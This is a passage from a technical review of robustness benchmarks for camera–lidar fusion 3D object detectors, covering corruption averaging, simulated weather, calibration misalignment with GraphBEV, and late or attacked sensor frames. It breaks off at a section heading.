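Three of MultiCorrupt's ten corruptions affect only the cameras, two affect only the lidar, and none removes the lidar completely. TransFusion loses only about 1% of its score on the camera-only corruptions, which raises its average, as in nuScenes-R. Excluding them lowers TransFusion's average from 0.824 to 0.753 and DeepInteraction's from 0.795 to 0.744, which narrows the gap from 0.029 to 0.009. On the two lidar-only corruptions, TransFusion has the lowest mean of the five detectors, at 0.742 compared with 0.769 for DeepInteraction.

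The same rows lower the overall score of a detector that relies on its cameras. CMT has the lowest score of any detector under added brightness. It still ranks first overall, and its lead over SparseFusion grows from 0.031 to 0.049 when the camera-only corruptions are left out.

A fusion detector can score high in the three camera-only rows and still do no better than lidar alone. Xie and colleagues report an NDS of 71.4 for BEVFusion-MIT and 69.3 for its lidar-only version, so the fusion detector has to keep 97% of its score under a camera fault to match the lidar-only version. Its MultiCorrupt scores in those rows are 0.967, 0.969 and 0.974, close to that threshold. In their own test with darkened images and clean lidar data, Xie and colleagues measured an NDS of 67.9, which is 1.4 points below the lidar-only score.

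A larger set of corruptions does not solve the averaging problem. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (2023), Dong, Kang and colleagues designed 27 corruptions with five severities each and applied them to KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo. They grouped the corruptions into weather, sensor noise, motion, changes to individual objects, and misalignment. Four affect only the cameras and thirteen affect only the lidar, roughly the reverse of the balance in nuScenes-R.

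TransFusion averages 58.7 mAP on the nuScenes version, against 66.4 on clean data. It keeps more than 95% of its clean score under 19 of the 27 corruptions, many of which are mild, such as slight noise on the points of single objects. But its score falls to 24.6 when the lidar loses part of its field of view, and to 9.0 when the motion compensation is wrong.

Motion compensation uses the vehicle's own movement to put lidar points measured at different moments into one coordinate system. Dong and colleagues disrupted it by adding small random errors to the vehicle's recorded position and rotation. The score of CenterPoint, which uses only lidar, fell from 59.3 to 11.0, so the fault lies in the point cloud and would affect almost any detector that depends on it. FUTR3D, a fusion detector that relies more on its images, still scored 31.9. Under image noise, however, it lost 12.9% of its score,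 while TransFusion lost 2.5%. Dong and colleagues call this a trade-off between robustness to image faults and robustness to point-cloud faults. An average over both kinds of fault hides which kind a detector handles better.

All these averages weight corruptions equally, so snowfall of 70 mm/h counts as much as a few dropped camera frames, regardless of how often each occurs or how dangerous it is. A developer who knows where a vehicle will drive would do better to look at the results for each corruption.

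### The wedge of lidar in RoboBEV

RoboBEV, a benchmark by Xie and colleagues, consists mainly of eight camera corruptions, which they applied to 30 camera-only detectors and three fusion detectors. To test the fusion detectors without cameras, they set every pixel to zero. To test them without lidar, they first deleted every point, but this reduced the NDS of every detector they tested to zero, so they instead kept only the points within 45° either side of straight ahead.

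| | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT, both sensors | 68.5 | 71.4 |
| BEVFusion-MIT, black images | 62.5 | 68.0 |
| BEVFusion-MIT, lidar wedge and images | 7.9 | 33.4 |
| BEVFusion-MIT built for cameras only | 35.6 | 41.2 |
| TransFusion, both sensors | 64.5 | 68.9 |
| TransFusion, black images | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| TransFusion, lidar wedge and images | 3.4 | 34.7 |

The decision is understandable, since detectors that all score zero cannot be ranked. But the paper labels the result "LiDAR failure", so a reader who does not notice the wedge could conclude that TransFusion keeps half its NDS when its lidar fails.

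The half of NDS that rates only matched boxes is misleading even with the wedge. TransFusion's mAP is down by 95%, so it finds almost nothing, but the few boxes it still produces are fairly accurate, and that accuracy supplies 33.0 of its 34.7 NDS points. Resistance ability would be 0.50 here if based on NDS and 0.05 if based on mAP. The scores in MultiCorrupt and MSC-Bench both use NDS, so they also understate a fault that makes a detector miss objects while leaving the remaining boxes precise.

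The scores under the wedge are surprisingly low. TransFusion kept 30% of its mAP with a 120° sector in Yu and colleagues' tests, so it should have kept well over 5% with a 90° sector. The two toolkits probably differ in some way besides the angle.

### Two faults at once

A storm affects both sensors together, and an electrical fault might do the same. MSC-Bench, which Liu, Zhao and colleagues built on nuScenes, contains sixteen corruptions, of which six pair a camera fault with a lidar fault. The camera fault is either a crash, in which two, four or five of the six cameras stop, or the loss of random frames. The lidar fault is one of three:

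- beam loss, which removes 8, 16 or 20 of the 32 beams (the benchmark calls this "cross sensor", because it imitates a switch to a cheaper lidar);
- crosstalk between lidars;
- incomplete echo, in which the lidar fails to register 75% to 95% of certain returns.

Each of these five faults also appears on its own. The other five corruptions are fog, snow, motion blur and two kinds of misalignment, taken from MultiCorrupt at the same settings. The summary score is again the mean ratio of NDS under corruption to clean NDS.

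| | Clean NDS | Mean share of NDS kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CMT | 72.9 | 67.2 |
| IS-Fusion | 74.0 | 62.1 |
| TransFusion | 70.8 | 60.1 |
| SparseFusion | 73.2 | 60.1 |
| DeepInteraction | 69.1 | 59.0 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 71.4 | 54.9 |

These values are far lower than MultiCorrupt's, partly because fourteen of the sixteen corruptions involve the lidar. BEVFusion-MIT, which was third of five in MultiCorrupt, is last here. Liu, Zhao and colleagues note that robustness does not follow clean accuracy closely, citing IS-Fusion, which has the best clean score but a disappointing robustness score. BEVFusion-MIT is a better example, because IS-Fusion still ranks second of the six for robustness.

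They report the most damage from beam loss, whether alone or combined with a camera crash or lost frames. A camera crash, lost frames and incomplete echo each do little damage alone, but the combination of incomplete echo with either camera fault does substantial damage. This would be expected if each sensor had been compensating for the other's faults.

MSC-Bench shares five corruptions with MultiCorrupt, which allows a rough estimate of the harm done by the others. If the shared five reduce BEVFusion-MIT's performance by the same amount in both benchmarks, its other eleven MSC-Bench results must average about 0.45 to produce the published mean. Two of those eleven are camera faults that should affect it very little, so the remaining nine would average about 0.33. The same calculation gives CMT an average of about 0.61 over the eleven. These estimates suggest that combined faults do far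 more harm than anything in MultiCorrupt except, perhaps, its most extreme settings.

Testing whether two faults together reduce accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects requires applying the same fault to the lidar alone, the cameras alone and both. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) did this on KITTI with simulated fog, rain, snow and sunlight in *Improving Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model against Weather Corruption*. The table gives the loss of average precision on cars, in points, under their heavier snow setting.

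| | Snow on lidar only | Snow on images only | Sum of the two | Snow on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirConv | 10.8 | 5.4 | 16.2 | 32.7 |
| Focals Conv | 26.3 | 21.3 | 47.6 | 58.4 |
| VFF | 28.8 | 4.7 | 33.5 | 38.7 |
| 3D-CVF | 30.4 | 1.0 | 31.5 | 31.5 |

Snow on both sensors lowers VirConv's accuracy by twice the sum of the drops from snow on each sensor alone. For 3D-CVF, the combined drop equals the sum of the separate ones. VirConv uses the images to generate extra 3D points, so each source can probably fill gaps left by the other, and that help disappears when snow degrades both. 3D-CVF loses almost no accuracy when snow affects only its images, so it has little help from the camera to lose.

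Since the four detectors also differ in their main networks, Huang and colleagues rebuilt them around a common one, and the contrast became stronger. With both inputs damaged, the VirConv design lost 39.1 points, compared with a sum of 14.0 when each input was damaged alone. The 3D-CVF design lost 29.0, compared with a sum of 27.9. The result also depends on the type of weather. Under strong sunlight, VirConv's combined loss equals the sum, at 9.5 points.

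A detector can therefore perform very well in every single-sensor test and still fail badly in heavy snow. VirConv scores 55.2 in heavy snow, the best of the four, but the expected score based on its single-sensor results was about 72.

Dong and colleagues found that fusion detectors can even do worse than lidar-only ones in such conditions. On their KITTI data, snow reduced the fusion detector Focals Conv from 85.9 to 34.8, while the lidar-only PV-RCNN fell from 84.4 to 52.4. Focals Conv also did worse than lidar-only detectors, which image noise cannot affect, when they added noise to both of its inputs. On nuScenes, however, the fusion detector TransFusion scored 63.3 in snow and the lidar-only CenterPoint scored 55.9. Whether a vehicle should drop its cameras in snow therefore depends on the detector and on how badly the snow affects each sensor, and the simulations disagree about how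 badly it does.

### Simulated and recorded weather

Dong and colleagues chose simulation because the datasets recorded in bad weather are small and come from other cities, vehicles and sensors. A detector trained on nuScenes that fails on such a recording might fail because of the snow, the streets or the lidar model. Adding simulated snow to nuScenes keeps the streets and the lidar the same. They state that detectors perform consistently on their synthetic weather and on real bad weather, but concede that a gap remains.

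The effect of simulated snow varies between benchmarks and datasets. On nuScenes, TransFusion loses 5% of its mAP in Dong and colleagues' snow and 25% of its NDS in MultiCorrupt's, although both benchmarks take the lidar part from the same published snowfall model. The benchmarks differ in severity settings, image effects and score, but NDS usually falls less than mAP, so using one score for both would probably widen the gap. Dong and colleagues' snow also lowers scores much more on KITTI than on nuScenes. They suspect that the rain in the nuScenes recordings made the detectors more robust to bad weather. KITTI's stricter overlap rule may contribute too.

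MultiCorrupt defines fog by visibility, but fogs with the same visibility can contain droplets of different sizes, which scatter laser light differently. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) calculated the scattering from the droplet sizes. In strong advection fog, which forms when moist air moves over a cold surface, accuracy on cars was about 10% lower. In moderate fog, the usual visibility-based approximation gave results comparable to the full calculation.

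Xie and colleagues used a different test of whether their simulated images resemble real recordings. They reasoned that if simulated darkness resembles night, a detector trained on it should improve on real night scenes. They trained the camera-only FCOS3D on the daytime or dry part of nuScenes, with and without simulated corruptions, and tested it on the rest.

| NDS of FCOS3D | Same conditions as training | Changed conditions | Changed conditions, after training with simulated corruptions |
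|---|---|---|---|
| Day to night | 38.7 | 8.5 | 12.5 |
| Dry to rain | 38.5 | 32.0 | 33.0 |

Xie and colleagues count the 45.8% gain at night as evidence that the simulation is valid. It is some evidence, because unrealistic images would not be expected to help. But the detector regained only 13% of what it had lost at night and 15% of what it had lost in rain. Training on simulated corruptions helps far more when the test data come from the same simulator. DETR3D recovered 58% of its loss under simulated darkness and 83% under simulated snow. These are different detectors, and the night scenes also show different streets, so the percentages are not exactly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the simulator captures only part of what makes real bad conditions difficult. The experiment also did not include fog, snow or lidar.

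*ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) offers a more direct comparison for snow on lidar, using detectors trained on equal amounts of data from different sources. Mixing real snow scans from CADC, a Canadian winter-driving dataset, with simulated snow scans improved detection in snow for every object class, compared with mixing the same real scans with clear-weather ones. Simulated snow so has something in common with real snow as training data. But a vehicle developer would want to know whether a 25% drop on a simulated benchmark predicts a 25% drop on the road, and this result doesn't establish that.

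Images from full driving simulators raise the same problem. *Adver-City* (2024), a simulated bad-weather dataset, is compared with recorded datasets on a similarity plot, where many of the samples overlap, but the paper states that current simulators cannot reproduce adverse weather accurately.

Dirt is the least studied of these conditions. MultiCorrupt, MSC-Bench, RoboBEV and the 27 corruptions of Dong and colleagues all leave out dirty lenses and dirty lidar windows. For nuScenes-R, Yu and colleagues photographed real mud on a film, but the film covered only a camera, and the mud spots look the same in any light or weather.

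### Results from 2026

*SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) tests a modified BEVFusion-MIT on five of MultiCorrupt's ten corruptions: beam loss, fog, motion blur and the two misalignments. The detector uses one shared network to process a top-down camera map, a top-down lidar map or a combination of both, and it is trained on a mix of all three cases. The best version combines the two maps by averaging them and has a resistance ability of 0.768.

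That figure is not comparable with CMT's 0.865, which includes the easy camera-only rows. Averaging the 2024 results over the same five corruptions gives a fairer comparison. This seems sound, because BEVFusion-MIT then gets 0.748 from the 2024 figures and 0.749 in the tests by Essl and colleagues. The table also gives the mean NDS under corruption, which their paper does not report.

| | Resistance ability, five corruptions | Mean NDS under them |
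|---|---|---|
| CMT (2024 figures) | 0.806 | 58.8 |
| SparseFusion (2024 figures) | 0.759 | 55.5 |
| SB-BEVFusion, averaging | 0.768 | 53.2 |
| SB-BEVFusion, keeping the larger value | 0.759 | 53.8 |
| UniBEV, another detector that can run on either sensor | 0.766 | 52.5 |
| BEVFusion-MIT (Essl and colleagues' run) | 0.749 | 52.7 |

CMT is still clearly ahead on both measures, but the other detectors rank differently on each. UniBEV has a higher ratio than BEVFusion-MIT because its clean score is lower, even though it scores slightly lower under corruption. Similarly, the SB-BEVFusion version with the highest ratio does not have the highest score under corruption.

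Essl and colleagues' training helped much more with missing sensors than with corrupted ones. Without cameras, the averaging version scored 64.5 mAP to BEVFusion-MIT's 56.4, and without lidar it scored 20.0 to 1.1. Under the five corruptions, it gained only half a point of NDS. Beemelmanns and colleagues suggested that training with missing sensors makes detectors more robust, but cautioned that this might not hold for every architecture. In this architecture, the benefit hardly extends to corrupted data, although the training was short and did not change the networks that process each sensor's raw data.

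Some papers, including *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026), still use the 27 corruptions of Dong and colleagues. *MambaFusion* reports an average of 68.5 mAP on the nuScenes version of this benchmark, 91.5% of its clean score and 7.2 points above BEVFusion. But the 20 corruption types it describes, in four categories, do not include misalignment. In the original results, temporal misalignment alone lowered TransFusion's mAP from 66.4 to 43.7.

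## BEVFusion and GraphBEV: small errors in camera–lidar calibration

A fusion detector applies its stored calibration to every frame, even if the sensors have moved since they were calibrated. Vibration, loose mounts and heat, which expands brackets, can all move a sensor, and a workshop that replaces a windscreen may put the camera behind it back at a slightly different angle. Song, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *GraphBEV* that people calibrate most sensor pairs by hand, which always leaves a small error from the start.

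The size of these errors is much less clear on real vehicles than in the benchmarks. Yu and colleagues rotate each camera's calibration by up to 5° and write that this matches real scenes, but they cite no measurements. Beemelmanns and colleagues use 1° to 3°, also without a source. An error of 5° moves a point 30 m away by 2.6 m, which looks more like the result of an impact than of drift.

### What a degree or a centimetre does

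A camera with focal length $f$, measured in pixels, shows a point at sideways position $X$ and depth $Z$ at the horizontal pixel position $u=fX/Z+c$, where $c$ is the image centre. If the stored calibration is wrong by a small sideways rotation $\delta$ (in radians) and a sideways shift $t$, the projected point moves by about

$$\Delta u\approx f\,\delta\left(1+\frac{X^2}{Z^2}\right)+\frac{f\,t}{Z}$$

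Apart from the factor in brackets, which depends on how far off-centre the point lies, only the shift term contains the distance to the point. In metres, the error is about $Z\delta$ from the rotation and $t$ from the shift, so only the rotation part grows with distance. The table uses a focal length of 1,266 pixels, about that of the front camera in nuScenes, and a point near the image centre.

| Distance | 1° rotation, in metres | 1° rotation, in pixels | 5 cm shift, in metres | 5 cm shift, in pixels |
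|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.17 | 22 | 0.05 | 6.3 |
| 30 m | 0.52 | 22 | 0.05 | 2.1 |
| 50 m | 0.87 | 22 | 0.05 | 1.3 |

At the edge of a 1,600-pixel-wide image, the same 1° rotation moves the point by about 31 pixels. Distant objects look smaller, so the same pixel shift matters more for them. A pedestrian 0.6 m wide spans 76 pixels at 10 m but only 25 at 30 m, where a 1° error almost moves the lidar points off the person.

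The shifts in nuScenes-R are at most 1 cm, which moves a point 10 m away by no more than 1.3 pixels, so its misalignment test is practically a rotation test. The 1 m shift that Bai and colleagues applied to TransFusion displaces a point 10 m away as much as a 5.7° rotation would, but a point 30 m away only as much as a 1.9° rotation.

### The error inside BEVFusion-MIT

BEVFusion-MIT uses the calibration twice on the way from image to top-down map, and an error does damage both times.

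One use of the calibration is to assign camera features to grid squares. With a 1° error, the features of a car 30 m away are placed half a metre to the side, which is a little more than one square. The convolutional layers applied after the camera and lidar features are stacked can at least partly compensate for an offset of that size.

The other use is in estimating depth. According to Song and colleagues, the detector estimates depth from both the image and the lidar points. It projects the points into the image and gives the network their measured distances, which it treats as correct. Suppose a pedestrian stands 30 m away in front of a wall at 45 m. With a 22-pixel shift, most of the pixels that show the pedestrian receive the distance of the wall, or no distance at all. A sideways error of half a metre can then become a depth error of 15 m, which is far too large for the later layers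 to correct.

Song and colleagues added the misalignment noise of Dong and colleagues to the nuScenes validation data but not to the training data. BEVFusion-MIT fell from 68.5 to 60.8 mAP. The lidar-only version of TransFusion scores 65.1, so a vehicle with this fault would do better to ignore its cameras. Xie and colleagues, starting from the same clean score of 68.5, measured 62.5 for BEVFusion-MIT with every image black. Misaligned images do more harm than black ones because they add wrong information that the network has learned to rely on.

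Dropping the lidar instead would not remove the problem. The camera-only detector DETR3D also needs the calibration to find the pixels for each candidate object, and it lost almost a third of its mAP in the nuScenes-R misalignment test.

The losses differ widely between classes. BEVFusion-MIT loses 14.3 points on trucks, 13.6 on motorcycles and 12.5 on bicycles, but only 2.1 on pedestrians. These losses do not fit Song and colleagues' argument that small objects are the most sensitive to misalignment, though the argument makes geometric sense. How much the images were contributing seems to matter more. A lidar-only detector already scores 86.6 on pedestrians, and BEVFusion-MIT's images add less than two points to that, compared with about nine on bicycles. Trucks fit this explanation less well, since images add only five points there.

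### GraphBEV's repair

Mixing neighbouring squares is a simple way to tolerate features that land a square or two off. Kårefjärds and colleagues did this in the fusion layers of BEVFusion-PKU. One branch of their network shrinks the 200 × 200 map to 100 × 100 and enlarges it again, which mixes features from adjacent squares. Another does the same while also compressing the feature channels, and a third keeps the map at full resolution to protect accuracy when nothing is wrong. They report that this works better than other fusion layers on misaligned data. But mixing cannot correct a feature that a wrong depth has placed 15 m away.

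GraphBEV, which Song and colleagues built on BEVFusion-MIT, therefore starts by correcting the depths. Its LocalAlign module projects the lidar points into the image as before. For each projected point, it then finds the eight nearest projected points in the image and collects their depths too. If the calibration is off by a few pixels, the correct depth for a pixel is probably among these neighbours. A small network encodes the original and neighbouring depths, combines them with the image features, and outputs a new probability for each possible depth. When the collected depths differ, for example 30 m and 45 m, the network can use the image features to choose between them.

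The features still go to grid squares computed from the faulty calibration, so a second module, GlobalAlign, works on the top-down maps. During training, Song and colleagues add random offset noise to the camera part of the stacked map. A few convolutional layers look at the result and predict an offset, two numbers, for each grid square. The module resamples the map according to these offsets, and training minimises the difference from the map that the network would have produced without the noise:

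$$L_{\text{align}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\left(\hat F_i-F^{D}_i\right)^2$$

Here $\hat F$ is the fused map from clean features, $F^{D}$ is the corrected map, and $N$ is the number of elements. At test time no noise is added, and the module applies the offsets it predicts. Somewhat oddly, the published equations resample the lidar map, although Song and colleagues regard it as the more accurate of the two.

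| mAP on nuScenes | Clean | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT | 68.5 | 60.8 |
| with GlobalAlign only | 68.9 | 63.1 |
| with LocalAlign only | not clearly reported | 67.0 |
| GraphBEV (both modules) | 70.1 | 69.1 |

LocalAlign recovers 6.2 points and GlobalAlign 2.3, so wrong depths probably cause most of the loss. The nuScenes-R results also suggest this. BEVFusion-PKU, whose camera map does not depend on lidar, lost only half a point in that test, although the noise was different. Together, the two modules add about 8 milliseconds to a processing time of 133 milliseconds.

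GraphBEV also gains 1.6 points on clean data. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that even the nuScenes calibration contains small errors. The results by distance fit that reading. GraphBEV gains 2.1 points on objects beyond 30 m, where a small rotation error matters most, and loses 0.8 points within 20 m. The extra network capacity could also explain some of the gain.

GraphBEV appears to contain a mistake in the experiment supporting its choice of eight neighbours. The experiment compares settings from 5 to 25 under misalignment and reports 70.1 for eight and 69.8 for twelve. But 70.1 is GraphBEV's clean score, and its misaligned score in the main results is 69.1. If 69.1 is the right figure for eight, twelve neighbours would be better. The choice isn't critical, because even the worst settings score 67.1.

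Song, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *GraphBEV++*, replace the fixed number with one that grows with distance:

$$K_i=\text{clip}\big(K_{\min}+\alpha\log(1+z_i),\,K_{\min},\,K_{\max}\big)$$

where $z_i$ is the depth of the projected point, $\alpha$ sets how fast the number grows, and the clip function keeps the result between the two limits, for example 4 and 16. A distant object covers fewer pixels, so the correct depth may be several points away. During training the number depends on the size of the labelled object instead, which is not available on the road.

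The new work also adapts the repair to BEVFormer-M, where each square of the top-down map collects image features from the pixels the calibration projects it onto, without estimating depth. A four-step denoising network replaces GlobalAlign's single prediction.

| mAP on nuScenes | Clean | Misaligned | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT | 68.5 | 60.8 | 7.7 |
| BEVFormer-M | 70.9 | 63.2 | 7.7 |
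| SparseFusion | 70.4 | 64.7 | 5.7 |
| TransFusion | 67.3 | 66.4 | 0.9 |
| GraphBEV | 70.1 | 69.1 | 1.0 |
| GraphBEV++, on BEVFusion-MIT | 70.7 | 69.3 | 1.4 |
| GraphBEV++, on BEVFormer-M | 71.4 | 69.1 | 2.3 |

The three detectors at the top fall below the lidar-only score of 65.1, while the others stay above it. GraphBEV++ gains only 0.2 points over the 2024 version under misalignment. Its main contribution is to show that neighbouring information also helps a detector with no depth estimate to correct, since BEVFormer-M gains 5.9 points.

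An alternative is to train an ordinary detector on misaligned data. The GraphBEV++ paper tries this on two systems that go from sensor data to a planned route, UniAD (cameras only) and FusionAD (cameras and lidar). Both became more robust to severe misalignment but noticeably worse on clean data, so a developer would be accepting worse performance in normal driving to protect against an occasional fault.

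### Learning where to look

TransFusion has no repair module, but it loses less accuracy than GraphBEV when the calibration is off. It uses the calibration only to place its attention mask, and if the mask is wide enough, the object is still inside it after a 22-pixel shift. Images also add only 2.2 points to TransFusion's lidar-only score, so it has less accuracy to lose when they are misaligned.

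*PoIFusion* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes an intermediate approach. It represents each candidate object as a 3D box and takes the box's centre and eight corners. From the candidate's features, it predicts an adjustment to the box and a separate shift for each of the nine points. It then projects the shifted points into the image with the stored calibration and reads the image features there. It repeats this process six times, refining the box each time.

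Deng and colleagues added the shifts because a correctly projected 3D box fits an object loosely in the image, so its corners often fall on the background. The shifts may also help when the calibration is wrong, but the network predicts them before it reads the image features at the new points, so at first it has no information about whether a camera has turned. In later rounds the candidate includes some image features, so the network could in principle correct for the error.

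Searching the whole image would remove most of the dependence on projection. Deng and colleagues object that such global attention needs a lot of computation and memory, and makes it hard to pick out one object's features in a scene as large as a street. Projection takes little computation and is precise as long as the calibration is right.

### Why two benchmarks disagree about TransFusion

Misalignment barely affects TransFusion in nuScenes-R. In MultiCorrupt, however, TransFusion keeps only 68.5% of its NDS, the lowest share of the five detectors, even though MultiCorrupt's rotations are smaller and affect only part of the data.

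The likely explanation is that the two tests alter different data. Yu and colleagues add noise to the calibration of each camera and leave the lidar points alone. Beemelmanns and colleagues describe an offset between the point cloud and the images, which they list as affecting both sensors. When they explain TransFusion's weakness, they count spatial misalignment among the disturbances of the lidar data. Their tool also writes a new copy of the dataset, so it can change the recorded points.

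The scores support this. An error that affects only the use of the images should not hurt TransFusion much more than losing the images altogether, and with black images it keeps 94% of its NDS, according to Xie and colleagues. MultiCorrupt's misalignment affects 40% of the data on average, so even if it made all those images useless, TransFusion should keep about 97%. It keeps only 68.5%, which is hard to explain unless the misalignment also affects the lidar data, from which TransFusion gets its candidates. The ranking of the detectors fits too. TransFusion does far better than BEVFusion-MIT when only the calibration is wrong (66.4 against 60.8 mAP in Song and colleagues' test), but slightly worse under MultiCorrupt's misalignment.

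The loss is still surprisingly large. If 40% of the data accounts for a 31.5% loss, the affected frames must lose most of their score, but a turn of 1° to 3° displaces objects at 30 m by only 0.5 to 1.6 m, often within the nuScenes distance limits. The corruption also includes a translation, which may explain some of the loss, but Beemelmanns and colleagues do not list its size. Another possible explanation is that the tool turns individual scans. Detectors for nuScenes usually stack several consecutive scans into one cloud, and stacking turned scans on unturned ones would smear every object. The faulty motion compensation tested by Dong and colleagues has a similar effect, and TransFusion lost most of its mAP under it.

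If this reading is right, MultiCorrupt's result for CMT also needs careful interpretation. CMT has the best score of the five, which Beemelmanns and colleagues credit to the way it matches image and lidar features through learned position codes. That score would be evidence that CMT tolerates a displaced lidar, but weaker evidence that it tolerates a camera that has turned on its mount, which is the more common meaning of calibration drift.

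### Finding and correcting drift on the road

A vehicle can check its calibration by comparing its lidar and camera data. Lidar depth jumps at the outline of a car or a pole, and the image usually has an edge in the same place. Jesse Levinson and Sebastian Thrun built a monitor on this idea in 2013. It projects the depth jumps into the image and scores how well they line up with image edges, first with the stored calibration and then with many slightly altered versions. If a good share of the altered versions score higher, the stored calibration is probably wrong. The method works without a calibration target if the scene has enough outlines.

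Neural networks can estimate the correction directly. RegNet, which Nick Schneider and colleagues presented in 2017, takes an image and the projected lidar depths and outputs the rotation and translation that would align them. It reduced errors of up to 20° and 1.5 m to averages of 0.28° and 6 cm. By the geometry above, the remaining rotation error still shifts points by about 6 pixels, and the translation error shifts points 10 m away by nearly 8. LCCNet, by Xudong Lv and colleagues in 2021, reduced the averages to 0.017° and 0.3 cm, or about 0.4 pixels each.

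The LCCNet result would be more than good enough for any detector discussed here, but the researchers measured it by adding known errors to the calibration supplied with KITTI and checking how well the network undid them. This treats the supplied calibration as the truth, although it is probably not accurate to a hundredth of a degree. The test also doesn't show how well the network works with a different car or camera.

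Online calibration can help with errors from a loose mount or a replaced windscreen, because these last for hours or months and software can average its estimate over many frames. Song and colleagues' claim that it cannot correct small calibration errors at all is therefore too strong, though it is closer to the truth for vibration. Yu and colleagues argue only that bumps disturb the cameras all the time, so a correction based on the last few seconds is already out of date. Detectors have to tolerate that part of the error themselves.

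Comparing one camera with the lidar also doesn't show which of them has moved. If only one of a vehicle's six cameras is misaligned with the lidar, that camera has probably turned, but if all six are off by the same rotation, the lidar has more likely moved. A displaced lidar is worse because its boxes are in the wrong place even without fusion. Switching off the cameras would help BEVFusion-MIT when a camera has turned, but it wouldn't correct those boxes.

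## DejaVu: late sensor frames, by accident and by attack

Even with perfect calibration, a fusion detector receives misaligned inputs if its images and its lidar scan come from different moments. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called DejaVu that causes this mismatch deliberately. In one test, lidar data one frame out of date cut a detector's score on cars from 84.1 to 9.7. Frames also arrive late by accident, and tests of accidental delay help explain why the score fell so far.

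### How a vehicle pairs its frames

Cameras typically take 30 to 60 images a second and lidars make 10 to 20 scans, according to Shahriar and colleagues. An image therefore rarely has a scan from the same instant, and the software has to choose which scan to pair with it, which requires the sensors' clocks to agree. Each sensor has a small computer with its own clock, and a protocol on the vehicle's network synchronizes these clocks, often to within a microsecond. The sensor's computer writes the time into the header of every message it sends.

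The computer that runs the detector keeps a short queue of recent messages from each sensor. For an image stamped $t_C$, it finds the scan whose stamp $t_L$ is closest and accepts the pair if

$$|t_C-t_L|\le\tau$$

where $\tau$ is a tolerance window. ROS 2, open-source messaging software for robots and self-driving systems, includes a ready-made tool for this. Shahriar and colleagues set its tolerance to 0.1 s in their test rig. At 10 scans a second, 0.1 s is the whole gap between one scan and the next, so if a scan goes missing, the software can pair the image with the previous scan and the pair still passes.

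The check compares only the timestamps, so it works as long as each stamp is close to the time $u$ at which the sensor captured the data. If a stamp is wrong, $|t_C-t_L|$ can be almost zero while $|u_C-u_L|$ is half a second. This can happen without an attack. On the test rig, for example, each sensor's computer stamps a message when it sends it, so the header doesn't record any delay before sending.

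### Late and frozen frames in ordinary operation

*AsyncBEV* (Wang, Caesar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on compensating for delay, lists several ordinary causes of late frames. Software modules compete for the same processors, which can delay or drop a frame. Some sensors, including many radars, cannot take measurements on command, so their data never line up exactly with data from the other sensors. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, Yu and colleagues add another cause, a failed connection between a sensor and the computer. The public recordings contain few late frames because the makers of nuScenes discarded badly synchronised scenes. Researchers therefore simulate a delay by replacing current data with older data.

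Yu and colleagues found that performance fell linearly as they froze more frames, whether the frozen frames were scattered through a recording or consecutive. The table shows the share of clean mAP that each detector kept with half of the frames frozen, calculated from their scores.

| | Lidar frozen, nuScenes | Cameras frozen, nuScenes | Lidar frozen, Waymo | Cameras frozen, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
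| TransFusion | 50% | 99% | 45% | 100% |
| MVX-Net | 58% | 79% | 46% | 97% |
| PointAugmenting | 54% | 90% | 47% | 98% |
| CenterPoint (lidar only) | 46% | – | 45% | – |

Detectors lose about half of their score when half of the lidar frames are frozen, so they must score almost nothing on a frozen frame. Some scores fall by more than half, probably because boxes drawn at objects' old positions also count as false alarms. Lidar-only CenterPoint loses as much as the fusion detectors, so most of the damage comes from the old lidar data, and the mismatch between the sensors adds little.

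When MultiCorrupt froze an average of 40% of frames, the five detectors that Beemelmanns and colleagues tested lost 21% to 26% of their NDS. A detector that scored nothing on the frozen frames would lose only about 19%, because mAP makes up half of NDS. Although the losses look milder, these results therefore also suggest that a frozen frame is of very little use to a detector.

### What one late frame did to two detectors

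Shahriar and colleagues took pretrained detectors and fed them data up to five frames old. They tested MVX-Net on KITTI and BEVFusion-MIT on nuScenes.

| Average precision | On time | Lidar one frame late | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVX-Net, cars | 84.1 | 9.7 | 88% |
| MVX-Net, pedestrians | 87.6 | 34.2 | 61% |
| MVX-Net, cyclists | 73.2 | 32.9 | 55% |
| BEVFusion-MIT, cars | 88.8 | 30.5 | 66% |
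| BEVFusion-MIT, pedestrians | 88.1 | 57.2 | 35% |
| BEVFusion-MIT, motorcycles | 75.9 | 46.6 | 39% |

Late camera frames hardly changed MVX-Net's scores, but one late camera frame lowered BEVFusion-MIT's car score by 7.4%. With both sensors one frame late, its car score fell to 9.6.

There is a simpler explanation for that last result than the compounding effect Shahriar and colleagues describe. Camera and lidar data that are equally late still match, so the detector may well find the cars but place them where they were one frame ago. When only the lidar is late, the images still supply some current information, which would explain why the score stays at 30.5. The 9.6 would then reflect the age of the data more than any weakness in how the network fuses them. Longer lidar delays barely changed BEVFusion-MIT's scores, which is odd because a scan five frames old should match fewer objects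 than a scan one frame old.

Tracking showed the opposite pattern. MMF-JDT, a network that detects objects and follows them from frame to frame, lost 73% of its tracking accuracy (MOTA) on cars when the cameras were three frames late. MOTA falls when the tracker misses objects, raises false alarms or confuses two objects. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that a tracker depends less on precise 3D boxes than a detector does, and that image texture helps it tell one car from another.

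Delaying both sensors by a constant five frames lowered MMF-JDT's accuracy by only 1.4%, whereas random delays in both lowered it by 60.5%. Random delays put frames out of order, which matters to a tracker. But the constant delay should also have lowered accuracy noticeably, because tracks that are half a second old should be in the wrong place, as BEVFusion-MIT's boxes were. The tracking test probably compared the tracks with labels from the delayed moment, in which case it measured whether they were consistent and not whether they were up to date.

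### Why a single frame costs so much

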